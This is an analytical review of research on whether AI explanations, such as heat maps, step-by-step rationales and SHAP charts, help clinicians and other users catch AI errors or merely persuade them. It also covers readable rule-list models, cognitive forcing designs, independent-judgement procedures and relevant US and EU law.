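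Written rationales give people more to check. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a trial by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), included the case of a 59-year-old woman with a mass in her right eye socket, several years of blindness in that eye, and masses in her liver. GPT-4 correctly suggested a melanoma of the eye that had spread. Its step-by-step rationale was that the long blindness was a sign of an old eye disease, that melanoma can spread from the eye to other organs, and that the liver masses were evidence that it had. A radiologist can compare each step with the scans, the case notes and their knowledge of eye tumours. If the rationale had misdescribed the mass, the radiologist would have had reason to doubt the diagnosis.

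### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Many explanations are *post hoc*, meaning a separate program produces them after the model has answered. The program only approximates the model, so critics conclude that doctors learn little from its explanations.

Hatherley and colleagues accept that these explanations are approximations, but argue that doctors already rely on similar ones from human experts. For example, a dermatologist may recognize a melanoma at a glance and only afterwards point to its uneven border. The border may not be what made her think of melanoma, but a colleague can still look at it and agree or disagree.

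A reason can also justify a decision that it did not cause. In their example, a manager rejects an upgrade to his organization's technology, citing a lack of money, because he is worried about what it would do to his own role. If the money really is lacking, he has still given a good reason. But anyone who believed him would wrongly expect him to agree once the money arrived. Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Similarly, a rationale that cites a real shadow on a scan could support the diagnosis for one patient and still mislead the doctor about how the model will handle the next.

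They also point out that scientists learn from idealized models that are literally false, and they cite an experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They think a doctor who can make such predictions partly understands what drives the system and can better judge how much weight to give it. But predicting a model's output is only a proxy task, so the experiment doesn't show that doctors would catch more errors.

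Critics also object that AI explanations can be biased and make people overconfident. Hatherley and colleagues reply that human explanations have the same faults, and they see no reason to hold AI to a higher standard. This reply is less convincing, because a single flawed system can mislead doctors in every hospital that buys it, whereas an overconfident consultant misleads the colleagues who ask her. The comparison with human experts is strongest where doctors can test the AI's reasons as they would test a colleague's.

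### When checking is easier than deciding

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only as far as it lets people verify the advice, and that for a single decision this matters more than whether the explanation faithfully reflects how the AI reached its answer. Its main example is a maze. Someone has to say whether any path leads from the entrance to the exit, and the AI answers yes. If the AI gives only that answer, she has to solve the maze herself to check it. If the AI also draws its path, she only has to trace it and make sure it doesn't cross a wall.

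This can make even a very poor AI useful. Fok and Weld imagine someone called Avery, who sorts images into 1,000 categories and gets 80% of them right. Avery's AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations always reveal when. Avery accepts those answers and sorts the other images without help, for an expected accuracy of

0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82.

Without the explanations, Avery would do best to ignore the AI.

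A small change to the task can remove the benefit. Suppose the maze has three exits and the person must decide which has the shortest path. Fok and Weld expect that drawing all three paths would help, but that drawing only the path to the AI's chosen exit would hardly help, because the person would still have to find the other two. Diagnosis often resembles this harder question. A rationale can show that pneumonia fits a patient's symptoms without showing that it fits them better than heart failure does.

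The same type of explanation can let people check AI advice on one task but not on another. If an AI gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the sentence that confirms it in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. If it labels a film review positive and highlights praise for the special effects, the reader still has to read the rest of the review, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

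Fok and Weld used this idea to sort 29 tasks from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five of them, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. This happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people did as well when they saw just the AI's answer and its confidence. However, Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were out. The five tasks whose explanations they thought allowed it were mazes, trivia and other question-answering tasks. They thought the explanations did not allow it in the tasks on treating sepsis, detaining defendants before trial and predicting reoffending. Nobody can fully verify a prediction of reoffending at the time of the decision, because it depends on things that haven't happened yet.

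Explanations could still help by exposing an obvious flaw in the AI's reasoning. If an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights something outside the lung, its user should worry. Fok and Weld think that this rarely helps in practice. An AI can be wrong for a reason that sounds sensible, so its explanation reveals no obvious flaw. It can also be right for a bad reason, and a doctor who notices this may reject a correct diagnosis. Even if she doesn't, she has to work out the answer from scratch. In the University of Michigan's study of biased models, explanations that showed irrelevant cues did not restore clinicians' accuracy.

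In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) tested whether people check an AI's answers more when checking takes little effort. They treat overreliance as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they would gain from a right answer. In five experiments, a total of 731 people recruited online worked with a simulated AI to find which of four exits led out of a maze. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time without it, so neither was clearly the better one to rely on.

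In small mazes (10 squares by 10), which people could easily solve themselves, seeing the AI's path made no difference to how often they accepted a wrong exit. In 50-by-50 mazes, people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong exits than people who saw only the answer, and an exploratory analysis found that they were also more accurate overall. There was no clear effect in 25-by-25 mazes.

The format of the explanation mattered too. When the researchers gave the path as written directions ("left, up, right" and so on), people accepted wrong exits about as often as they did with no explanation. When the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people in that group accepted a wrong exit. People also accepted fewer wrong exits when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, participants valued explanations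 more when the mazes were harder or the explanations were easier to follow.

These experiments show that explanations can reduce overreliance, but the conditions were favourable. Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, a flaw anyone could recognize. A wrong diagnosis may come with reasons that all look sound. The result for written directions also gives reason to doubt written rationales, which a busy doctor has to read and match to the patient.

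### Step-by-step reasons in radiology

Spitzer and colleagues tested explanations by randomly assigning 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 real cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

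One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a short answer, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each, or one diagnosis with a step-by-step rationale. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in. The radiologists took part in late 2025, but the GPT-4 version was from February 2024.

| What radiologists saw | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no AI, in points (95% CI) | How often they followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
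|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 24 | – | – | – |
| Short answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| List of five diagnoses | 30 | 65% for its first choice, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step rationale | 23 | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

The ranges in the last column cover cases where GPT-4's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.

The comparison between step-by-step rationales and short answers best shows what the reasons added. Radiologists scored 7.2 points higher with the rationales (95% CI 0.3 to 14.2, P = 0.040). The short answers averaged 63 words, compared with 189 for the rationales, but some of them also included a brief reason, so the trial may understate what reasons add to a bare diagnosis.

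The 7.2-point gain may also overstate how much the explanations themselves helped, because GPT-4 was more accurate when it reasoned step by step, getting 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. Radiologists followed its correct step-by-step diagnoses about nine times in ten, so the extra correct case could have added up to 4.5 points to their accuracy (0.9 × 1/20), more than half of the gain.

The researchers tried to correct for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, step-by-step rationales were still associated with about 1.7 times the odds of a right diagnosis (P = 0.016). The researchers also repeated the analysis with only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, and found no significant effect of the rationales. The paper's sentence on this analysis is garbled, but accuracy was apparently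 94.0% with step-by-step rationales and 89.6% with short answers. Given the group sizes, these percentages fit a subset of just eight cases. With so few cases, and so little room for improvement above 89.6%, the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

The result also weakened when the researchers controlled for the radiologists' experience and technical skills. The gain over short answers was then 7.0 points and no longer significant (P = 0.081). When they controlled for decision time and text length, the gain shrank to 2.5 points. But length is part of the difference between a step-by-step rationale and a short answer, so this adjustment may have removed some of the real effect.

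The radiologists followed GPT-4's wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step rationales as with short answers. If they were checking its reasons, they should have caught more of its mistakes when it gave rationales. However, GPT-4 made only four mistakes in the step-by-step format, so the figures for wrong advice are rough. The radiologists followed right diagnoses more often with step-by-step rationales (91–94% of the time) than with short answers (81–90%). They did so no less often when the step-by-step rationale was wrong (94.0%) than when it was correct (90.8%). This is hard to reconcile with close checking of the reasons, although they may have confirmed the diagnosis from the images.

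Spitzer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians find and correct errors. Their evidence comes mostly from comparing these reasons with the lists of five. Radiologists who saw the lists usually followed GPT-4's first choice even when it was wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, so readers stop thinking of other possibilities. This counts against the idea that seeing the alternatives makes a diagnosis easier to check, at least if the AI has already ranked them.

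The researchers say they let accuracy differ between formats on purpose, because prompts also affect accuracy when hospitals use these models. They add that analysing only the cases where the formats agreed leaves out the ones where AI support made the most difference. This defence is reasonable for choosing which prompt a hospital should use, but it doesn't separate the benefit of reading reasons from the benefit of getting better answers. The researchers also report that GPT-4 alone did better than every group of radiologists, so even the best format did not achieve complementary performance.

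### Heat maps on chest X-rays

The X-ray experiment by Senoner and colleagues doesn't have this problem, because both groups of radiologists saw the same scores. Among the 113 radiologists, those who saw only the scores averaged 79.1% balanced accuracy, and those who also saw heat maps averaged 83.8%, a gain of 4.7 points (95% CI 1.1 to 8.3). Both groups spent about ten seconds on each image.

Both groups found 90.4% of the lesions, so the whole gain came from fewer false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists correctly cleared about 77% of the lesion-free images with heat maps and 68% without them. That is about four fewer false alarms per radiologist in 43 images, which could spare some healthy patients a CT scan.

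However, the radiologists did not get better at catching the AI's errors. With heat maps, they followed correct advice more often (82.1% of the time, up from 72.4%) but overruled wrong advice less often (50.8%, down from 57.7%). The AI was wrong on only five images, so the drop could be due to chance, but the result does not support the idea that heat maps help radiologists spot mistakes.

Hatherley and colleagues cite this paper as evidence that explanations let people check AI advice. Its discussion section says that experts with heat maps were more likely to overrule wrong advice, but this was true only of the 48 Siemens factory workers who inspected images of circuit boards, not of the radiologists. Heat maps raised the workers' balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% and the share of wrong advice they overruled from 86.4% to 96.9%. Fok and Weld's theory suggests a reason for the difference.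 A worker can see that a component is missing once a heat map highlights the empty spot on the board, whereas a faint spot on an X-ray may still be ambiguous after a radiologist has found it.

Heat maps could still improve radiologists' overall accuracy. If they raise accuracy by 9.7 points when the AI is right and lower it by 6.9 points when the AI is wrong, the net effect is positive as long as the AI is right more than about 42% of the time (6.9/16.6). No group saw random heat maps, so the experiment can't show whether the radiologists used the heat maps to check the score or just found the score more convincing with a picture.

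### Laws that assume people can check

American law treats the ability to check AI advice as a safeguard. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for the software's recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on it. A program that shows its reasons may therefore reach hospitals with less scrutiny than one that doesn't. But the condition concerns what clinicians can review, and specialists in both radiology experiments caught no more of the AI's errors when they had fuller reasons to review. A program could meet the condition without making bad recommendations easier to notice.

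Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them and rely on high-risk AI. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, reads the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask about medical recommendations that involve AI. Patients may have to wait, because an amendment in July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

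Patients can also turn to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but its Article 22 applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing, and in most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision. Ankolekar points out that the human oversight meant to protect patients may therefore weaken their claim to an explanation.

Neither law specifies what makes an explanation meaningful. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose screen shows an 87% probability of cancer and a heat map. When her patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, she realizes she can't say. More technical detail might not help the patient, since between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty finding, understanding or using health information. Ankolekar would rather patients learn what the system recommends, how confident it is, which groups it works less well for and what the alternatives are. Hospitals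 could test an explanation by asking patients about these points after the appointment.

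## The case that explanations persuade more than they inform

Sceptics doubt that a radiologist who looks where a heat map points is really checking the AI. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, object that a heat map shows which part of an image influenced the model's output but not what about that part mattered. The radiologist has to supply the reason herself, and she will usually think of a sensible one, whether or not the model used it.

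A model might give a chest X-ray a high score for pneumonia, with a heat map that colours the lower left lung. That region also contains the edge of the heart and several ribs, and its grain depends on the X-ray machine. A doctor who notices a faint shadow there will probably assume that it raised the score. But the score may be based on the grain, because most of the pneumonia cases in the model's training data came from one hospital's machine. If so, the doctor is wrong to take the heat map as confirmation of the shadow she saw.

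Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’* quotes a similar argument from Babic and colleagues. They say that reasons made up after the fact give people "ersatz understanding", a false impression that they understand the model better.

On this view, an explanation gives people reasons to accept the AI's recommendation whether the recommendation is right or wrong. It doesn't test the recommendation, because a test would have a different result when the recommendation was wrong.

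### An AI no better than its users

By 2020, several experiments had found that people decided more accurately when an AI explained its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, examined eight of them and found that in each one the AI alone was more accurate than people with its help. In one, people judging whether hotel reviews were fake scored 51.1% on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone scored 87.0%.

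Results like this can't show whether the explanations informed people or only persuaded them. People who accepted every recommendation in the hotel task would have raised their accuracy from 51% to 87%, so an explanation that only made people agree with the AI would have looked very helpful. When people are already as accurate as the AI, agreeing with everything doesn't improve their accuracy, so they can improve only by following it in the right cases.

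Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally good. More than 1,500 people recruited online either judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews, while people in pilot studies had scored 87% on the beer reviews and 85% on the book reviews. On the LSAT questions, the AI scored 65% and people in the pilot studies 67%. Participants learned after each question whether they were right, and they earned money for each correct answer. In the review tasks they got a bonus only for scoring above 90%, so nobody could earn it by copying the AI.

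The comparison group saw the AI's answer and a confidence score. The other groups also saw explanations. For reviews, the explanations highlighted either the words that most influenced the AI or a phrase that one of the researchers had chosen. For LSAT questions, they were short written arguments. Some groups saw only the case for the AI's answer, and others also saw the case for its second choice.

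The AI's advice helped even without explanations. On beer reviews, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence scored 89%, beating both the AI alone and people working without it (82%). On the other two tasks, people with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone. But adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, people who saw an explanation supporting the AI's answer did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, so their overall accuracy hardly changed.

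On the book reviews, however, highlights improved people's performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most of the AI's mistakes on this task were easy to spot, so participants learned to rely on it less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of participants in the book task said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% in the LSAT task. Obvious mistakes and immediate feedback may therefore protect people from persuasive explanations, but doctors often work without either.

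The comments also suggest that few people used the explanations to check the AI's reasoning. Only 17 participants (5%) described doing this, while 29 (9%) described using them to skim the text faster. People preferred highlights chosen by a researcher to those generated by a program, but were no more accurate with them.

Bansal and colleagues also tried to make explanations less one-sided. In one version, people saw the case against the AI's answer only when its confidence was low. This should have helped, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of reviews fell in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often on those reviews, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, perhaps partly because someone who doubts the AI's answer still has to find the right one.

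The LSAT result is weaker evidence than it looks. The AI couldn't produce good explanations, so one of the researchers wrote them, including an argument for each wrong answer that matched those for the right answers in tone and approximate length. That removed many of the clues that might have revealed a wrong answer. In the more recent LSAT experiment by Cohen and colleagues, written rationales helped people correct more of the AI's wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues also caution that their results may not apply to experts in fields such as medical diagnosis.

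### Heat maps that gave a biased model away

The University of Michigan's trial of deliberately biased models tested clinicians directly. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published it in JAMA in 2023.

The 457 participants were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states, with a median age of 34. In an online survey, they read up to nine cases of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. Each case included the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. For each case, the clinicians made three separate judgements of how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

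The first two cases had no AI input and served as a baseline. In the next six, the clinicians also saw an AI model's rating for each disease. Three used a reasonably accurate model and three used a biased one, which might, for instance, rate pneumonia as likely in any patient aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see only the ratings and 226 to see heat maps as well. The last case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague.

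The biased model's heat maps marked areas outside the lungs, such as bones. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team considered these flaws obvious and had expected clinicians to notice them and stop relying on the model.

At baseline, the clinicians got 73.0% of their judgements right (95% CI 68.3 to 77.8). The AI changed this as follows:

| What clinicians saw | Change from baseline, in points (95% CI) |
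|---|---|
| Accurate model, ratings only | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Accurate model, ratings and heat maps | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model, ratings only | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, ratings and heat maps | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

Most of the errors caused by the biased ratings were diagnoses of diseases that patients did not have. Heat maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the lost accuracy, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have made no difference.

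This is strong evidence that the heat maps did not solve the problem. Even the top of the interval, 7.2 points, is well short of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost. But the trial can't rule out that the heat maps recovered part of the loss, since 7.2 points would be more than half of it.

The trial also supports the persuasion view less than its reputation suggests. If heat maps made bad advice more convincing, clinicians should have done worse with them when the model was biased, but the estimate is that they did slightly better. The interval around that estimate still includes a small persuasive effect. The trial mainly shows that the heat maps failed to inform clinicians.

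The heat maps may have failed because reading them takes several steps. A clinician who sees colour over the spine and ribs has to know that it marks what the model used, realize that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, and conclude that the rating is worthless. Someone unfamiliar with heat maps might stop at the first step and take the colours for a technical quirk. Training might help, but the trial did not test it. The participants were also answering a survey instead of treating patients, and they were not radiologists, who read far more X-rays.

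### How an explanation could persuade

Explanations may draw attention away from the evidence. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, most of them ward managers who draw up shift plans. A program suggested six changes to a plan, such as giving a nurse a day off, and the participants accepted or declined each one. They did this once with short explanations ("reduction of overstaffing") and once without, in random order.

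With explanations, the median share of viewing time that participants spent on the advice panel rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, while the share they spent on the shift plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. The plan is where a manager would see that a change leaves the night shift short, so sceptics have some reason to worry. But the explanations added text to the panel, so some of the extra time there was inevitable. Participants also accepted almost the same number of suggestions either way, averaging 4.50 out of six with explanations and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed.

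With 16 people, the study could have missed a real effect on acceptance. It also did not measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions. Rollwagen and colleagues think the explanations may have reduced the need to check the plan by eye. Whether that would be a benefit or a danger depends on how good the suggestions were.

Written reasoning may also persuade by making the AI seem to understand the problem. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens in two stages. First, phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" make a language model seem to think. This alone doesn't make people defer to it, since they don't defer to every human who thinks. Second, people defer if they also believe that the model knows more than they do, which its reputation for superhuman accuracy encourages them to believe. They then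 replace their own judgement with the model's answer, when they should treat it as one more piece of evidence. Users may not even see the model's full reasoning, because many products instead show a summary by a smaller model or a label such as "analysing".

This is a theory, and Lack and colleagues ran no experiment to test it, but they describe earlier research that fits it. In one study, many participants failed to notice that two explanations prioritized opposite features. When an explanation contradicted known medical facts, some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". A clinician in the Michigan trial who thought this way could have seen the highlighted bones and trusted the model anyway. Lack and colleagues also cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to the source, even though checking was easy. Most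 web searches matter less than a diagnosis, so doctors may be more careful.

Clinicians may also be more easily persuaded when an explanation resembles their own thinking. In interviews with cardiovascular staff for *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, many participants liked bar charts made with SHAP, a common method of feature attribution, because the charts matched their clinical experience. One said that the top factor was what they "would have guessed at first glance", while another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. Such a match is some evidence that the model is using sensible information, but much weaker evidence that its advice is right for a particular patient, because a model can give weight to the right blood test and still give the wrong advice.

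*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) measured how much such wording influences clinicians. The 63 surgeons and physicians in the trial had all prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each written case, saw the AI's output, and decided again. The output was either the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, or the result with the chart and an interpretation in clinical language.

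The researchers measured acceptance by the *weight of advice*, which is 0 if someone keeps their first answer and 1 if they move all the way to the AI's. Among residents (doctors still in training), it averaged 0.51 with the result alone, 0.59 with the chart and 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Among senior doctors on the faculty, the averages were 0.34, 0.57 and 0.73. Not everyone responded this way, and the differences in surgical departments could easily have been due to chance.

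These figures show that wording can greatly increase the influence of the same kind of advice. The trial compared acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability but not accuracy, so it can't show whether the added influence improved decisions. The clinical interpretation may have given doctors a sound reason to change their minds. It also gave them more to read, and the trial had no uninformative explanation of similar length to test whether the extra length mattered.

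Asking clinicians whether an explanation swayed them is unlikely to show whether it did. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) cite a study by Nagendran and colleagues that found no correlation between how useful people said explanations were and how much the explanations influenced them.

### When persuasion is a benefit

Defenders of explanations can accept that they persuade and still want them. A doctor who is persuaded to accept a correct diagnosis treats her patient better, and doctors do reject good advice. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone did much better than the physicians who could use it, so a more persuasive GPT-4 might have helped. More agreement improves decisions whenever the AI's accuracy is above the break-even point. Clinicians in the Michigan trial did best when they saw the accurate model's ratings with heat maps, although they did only 1.5 points worse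 with the ratings alone.

Sceptics can reasonably reply that if explanations help only by making people agree with a better decision-maker, a hospital could benefit more by letting the AI decide. Hospitals keep doctors in charge partly to catch the AI's errors, and persuasion makes them less likely to do so. Persuasion also doesn't depend on the AI staying accurate. If a hospital buys a new scanner and the model starts misreading its images, the heat maps will look as convincing as before. Bansal and colleagues consider it "ethically fraught" to use explanations that merely soothe doctors into agreeing when the law or morality requires human judgement. They want explanations to be "informative, instead of just convincing".

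Defenders also reply that heat maps are a poor example. Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform* reports that heat maps did worse than clinicians and needed refinement. An explanation that is easier to check may do better. In the large mazes, seeing the AI's route made people accept fewer wrong answers, which is the opposite of what the persuasion view predicts. Radiologists accepted about as many of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses with step-by-step rationales as with short answers. In a dermatology trial described by Digital Health Insights, written rationales did not significantly improve physicians' accuracy but did bring their confidence closer to their accuracy. These results count against the strong claim that explanations always increase agreement, whether or not the AI is right. The sceptics' claim holds up better for explanations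 that are hard to check, as many in medicine are.

Explanations have also exposed flaws when experts used them to examine a whole model instead of a single recommendation. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model for predicting deaths in intensive care. A closer look showed that one of its strong predictors was a visit from a priest, which would become misleading if visiting patterns changed. Bansal and colleagues describe a model that had learned that a history of asthma reduces the risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts became suspicious when they saw how the model treated each factor across all patients. Such reviewers have time to look for patterns, but a doctor reading one patient's heat map usually doesn't.

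Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on rigorous testing, both on data from the hospital where developers built the model and on data from elsewhere. They caution against requiring models to be explainable before hospitals can use them. Lack and colleagues take a similar position, citing London, who compares AI to drugs. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials have shown that they are effective. Testing could also have caught a model like the one in Michigan that treated old age as a sign of pneumonia. Its errors would have stood out in a sample of patients over 80 who didn't have the disease, without anyone needing to interpret a heat map.

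But testing doesn't settle the case that defenders of explanations care about most, in which a doctor disagrees with the model about a particular patient. If the model is right for 90% of similar patients, the doctor has good reason to take it seriously, but she still doesn't know whether this patient is among the other 10%.

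## The case for changing the model or the order of work instead

Defenders and sceptics of explanations mostly argue about the same arrangement, in which an opaque model gives advice and a person decides what to do with it. A third group would rather change the arrangement, either by using a model simple enough for people to understand or by changing who judges first and who sees which information.

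### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to explanations that come from a second, simpler model. The second model can't match the first in every case, because if it did, a court or hospital could use it instead. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user can't tell which.

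Even an explanation that predicts a model's output well may give the wrong reasons for it. COMPAS is a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS that used race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that this doesn't follow. Age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a program that uses only those two can look as if it uses race.

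She would give the judge a model that fits on an index card. An algorithm called CORELS produced this one from data on Broward County, Florida. The judge reads down the list and stops at the first line that fits:

| Defendant | Prediction for the next two years |
|---|---|
| Male, aged 18 to 20 | Arrest |
| Aged 21 to 23, with two or three prior offences | Arrest |
| More than three prior offences | Arrest |
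| Anyone else | No arrest |

According to Rudin, this list is as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. If court staff got 1% of those entries wrong, about 73% of forms would contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰). A short list also makes omissions obvious. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and Rudin thinks many judges may not know this. The list ignores it too, but a judge who reads the list can see that and knows to weigh the charge herself.

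CORELS searches for the list with the lowest value of

share of past cases that the list gets wrong + λ × number of rules.

With λ at 0.01, CORELS adds a rule only if the rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. The number of possible rule lists is enormous, but CORELS found the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

Rudin says simple models usually do about as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and prior arrests. She suggests a rule against using an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version would only require organizations to report how accurate a readable model would be.

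Rudin's argument is harder to apply to X-rays, because nobody could diagnose pneumonia with three rules about pixels. She accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images and that interpretability is much harder to define for them, although she thinks designers can build some forms of it into image models without losing accuracy. She also describes a neural network that had learned to use the word "portable" on X-rays, a label for the type of machine. In her view, a readable model would have revealed this, but so would an explanation of the opaque one.

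Another objection is that Rudin's evidence concerns the accuracy of models, not the decisions of people who use them. A judge can see exactly why the list predicts that a 19-year-old man will be arrested. But the list predicts the same for every 19-year-old man, so she can't learn from it whether this one is an exception. People may also fail to use reasons they could easily check, as happened in an experiment on meals.

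### Making people think first

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed photographs of meals to 199 people online. For each meal, participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and choose a similar-tasting substitute with fewer. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognized and suggested substitutes, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. Participants could have noticed this by comparing its list with the photograph, but most didn't.

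The researchers suspected that people rarely think through each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is. So they tested three *cognitive forcing functions*, designs that push people to think as they decide. In the first, participants gave an answer before they saw the AI's and could then change it. The second showed the AI's suggestion only if they clicked a button, and the third made them wait 30 seconds for it.

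| Choosing the ingredient to remove | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but did not significantly improve overall accuracy. Judging from the figures, it made people slightly worse at using good advice, and their accuracy on meals where they received it fell from roughly 72% to 67%. Even with forcing, people caught far fewer of the AI's errors than they would have avoided on their own. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer committing first.

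Participants also found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64). People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to trust and like the system less, so a hospital that chose software by satisfaction survey could end up with the version that causes the most overreliance. The benefit was also uneven. Among people who enjoy demanding mental work, the share of wrong suggestions that they replaced with the best possible swap rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

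Everyone who had the AI's help could also see its explanations, so the experiment can't show whether forcing would work equally well with advice alone. If forcing worked by getting people to read the explanations, as the researchers intended, it makes explanations useful rather than replacing them.

### Keeping the two judgements apart

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, propose a procedure in which nobody sees the AI's answer before judging. They call it the *hybrid confirmation tree*, and it suits yes-or-no questions such as whether a mole is cancerous:

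1. A doctor judges the case without the AI.
2. The AI judges the same case without the doctor's answer.
3. If they agree, their answer stands.
4. If they disagree, a second doctor judges the case, also without the AI's help, and breaks the tie.

Suppose each doctor is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *p*, and their errors are independent. Then

accuracy = *hp* + *h*²(1 − *p*) + *h*(1 − *h*)*p*.

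The procedure is right when the first doctor and the AI are both right, when the AI is wrong but both doctors are right, and when the first doctor is wrong but the AI and the second doctor are right. If doctors are right 75% of the time and the AI 80%, the procedure is right 86% of the time, better than either alone.

Berger and colleagues tested the procedure on data from earlier experiments by pairing people who had judged the same cases without AI, so no one followed it in practice. It was more accurate than AI advice without explanations in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. They also compared it with 16 conditions that they classed as explained advice, covering 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The procedure was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and less accurate in three.

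All three losses came from the task of spotting fake hotel reviews, where people working alone barely beat chance and the AI was far more accurate. A second person's tie-break was therefore little better than a coin toss, so the formula gives the procedure an accuracy of about 70%. People who saw the AI's answers did better because they could simply follow them.

The 11 wins are less impressive than they sound. In three of them, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but not the AI's answer, so they had no advice to follow. Another seven came from Bansal and colleagues' tasks using beer and book reviews, and in each the 95% interval for the difference included zero. The remaining win, about three points, came from a study of dermatologists diagnosing melanoma, the only one of the 16 conditions that involved medicine.

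In the ten datasets without explanations, the procedure's advantage came from cases where people disagreed with the AI and the AI was right. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of these cases, while people who saw its advice switched to its answer in only 34%. When the AI was wrong, the second person rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who saw its advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time.

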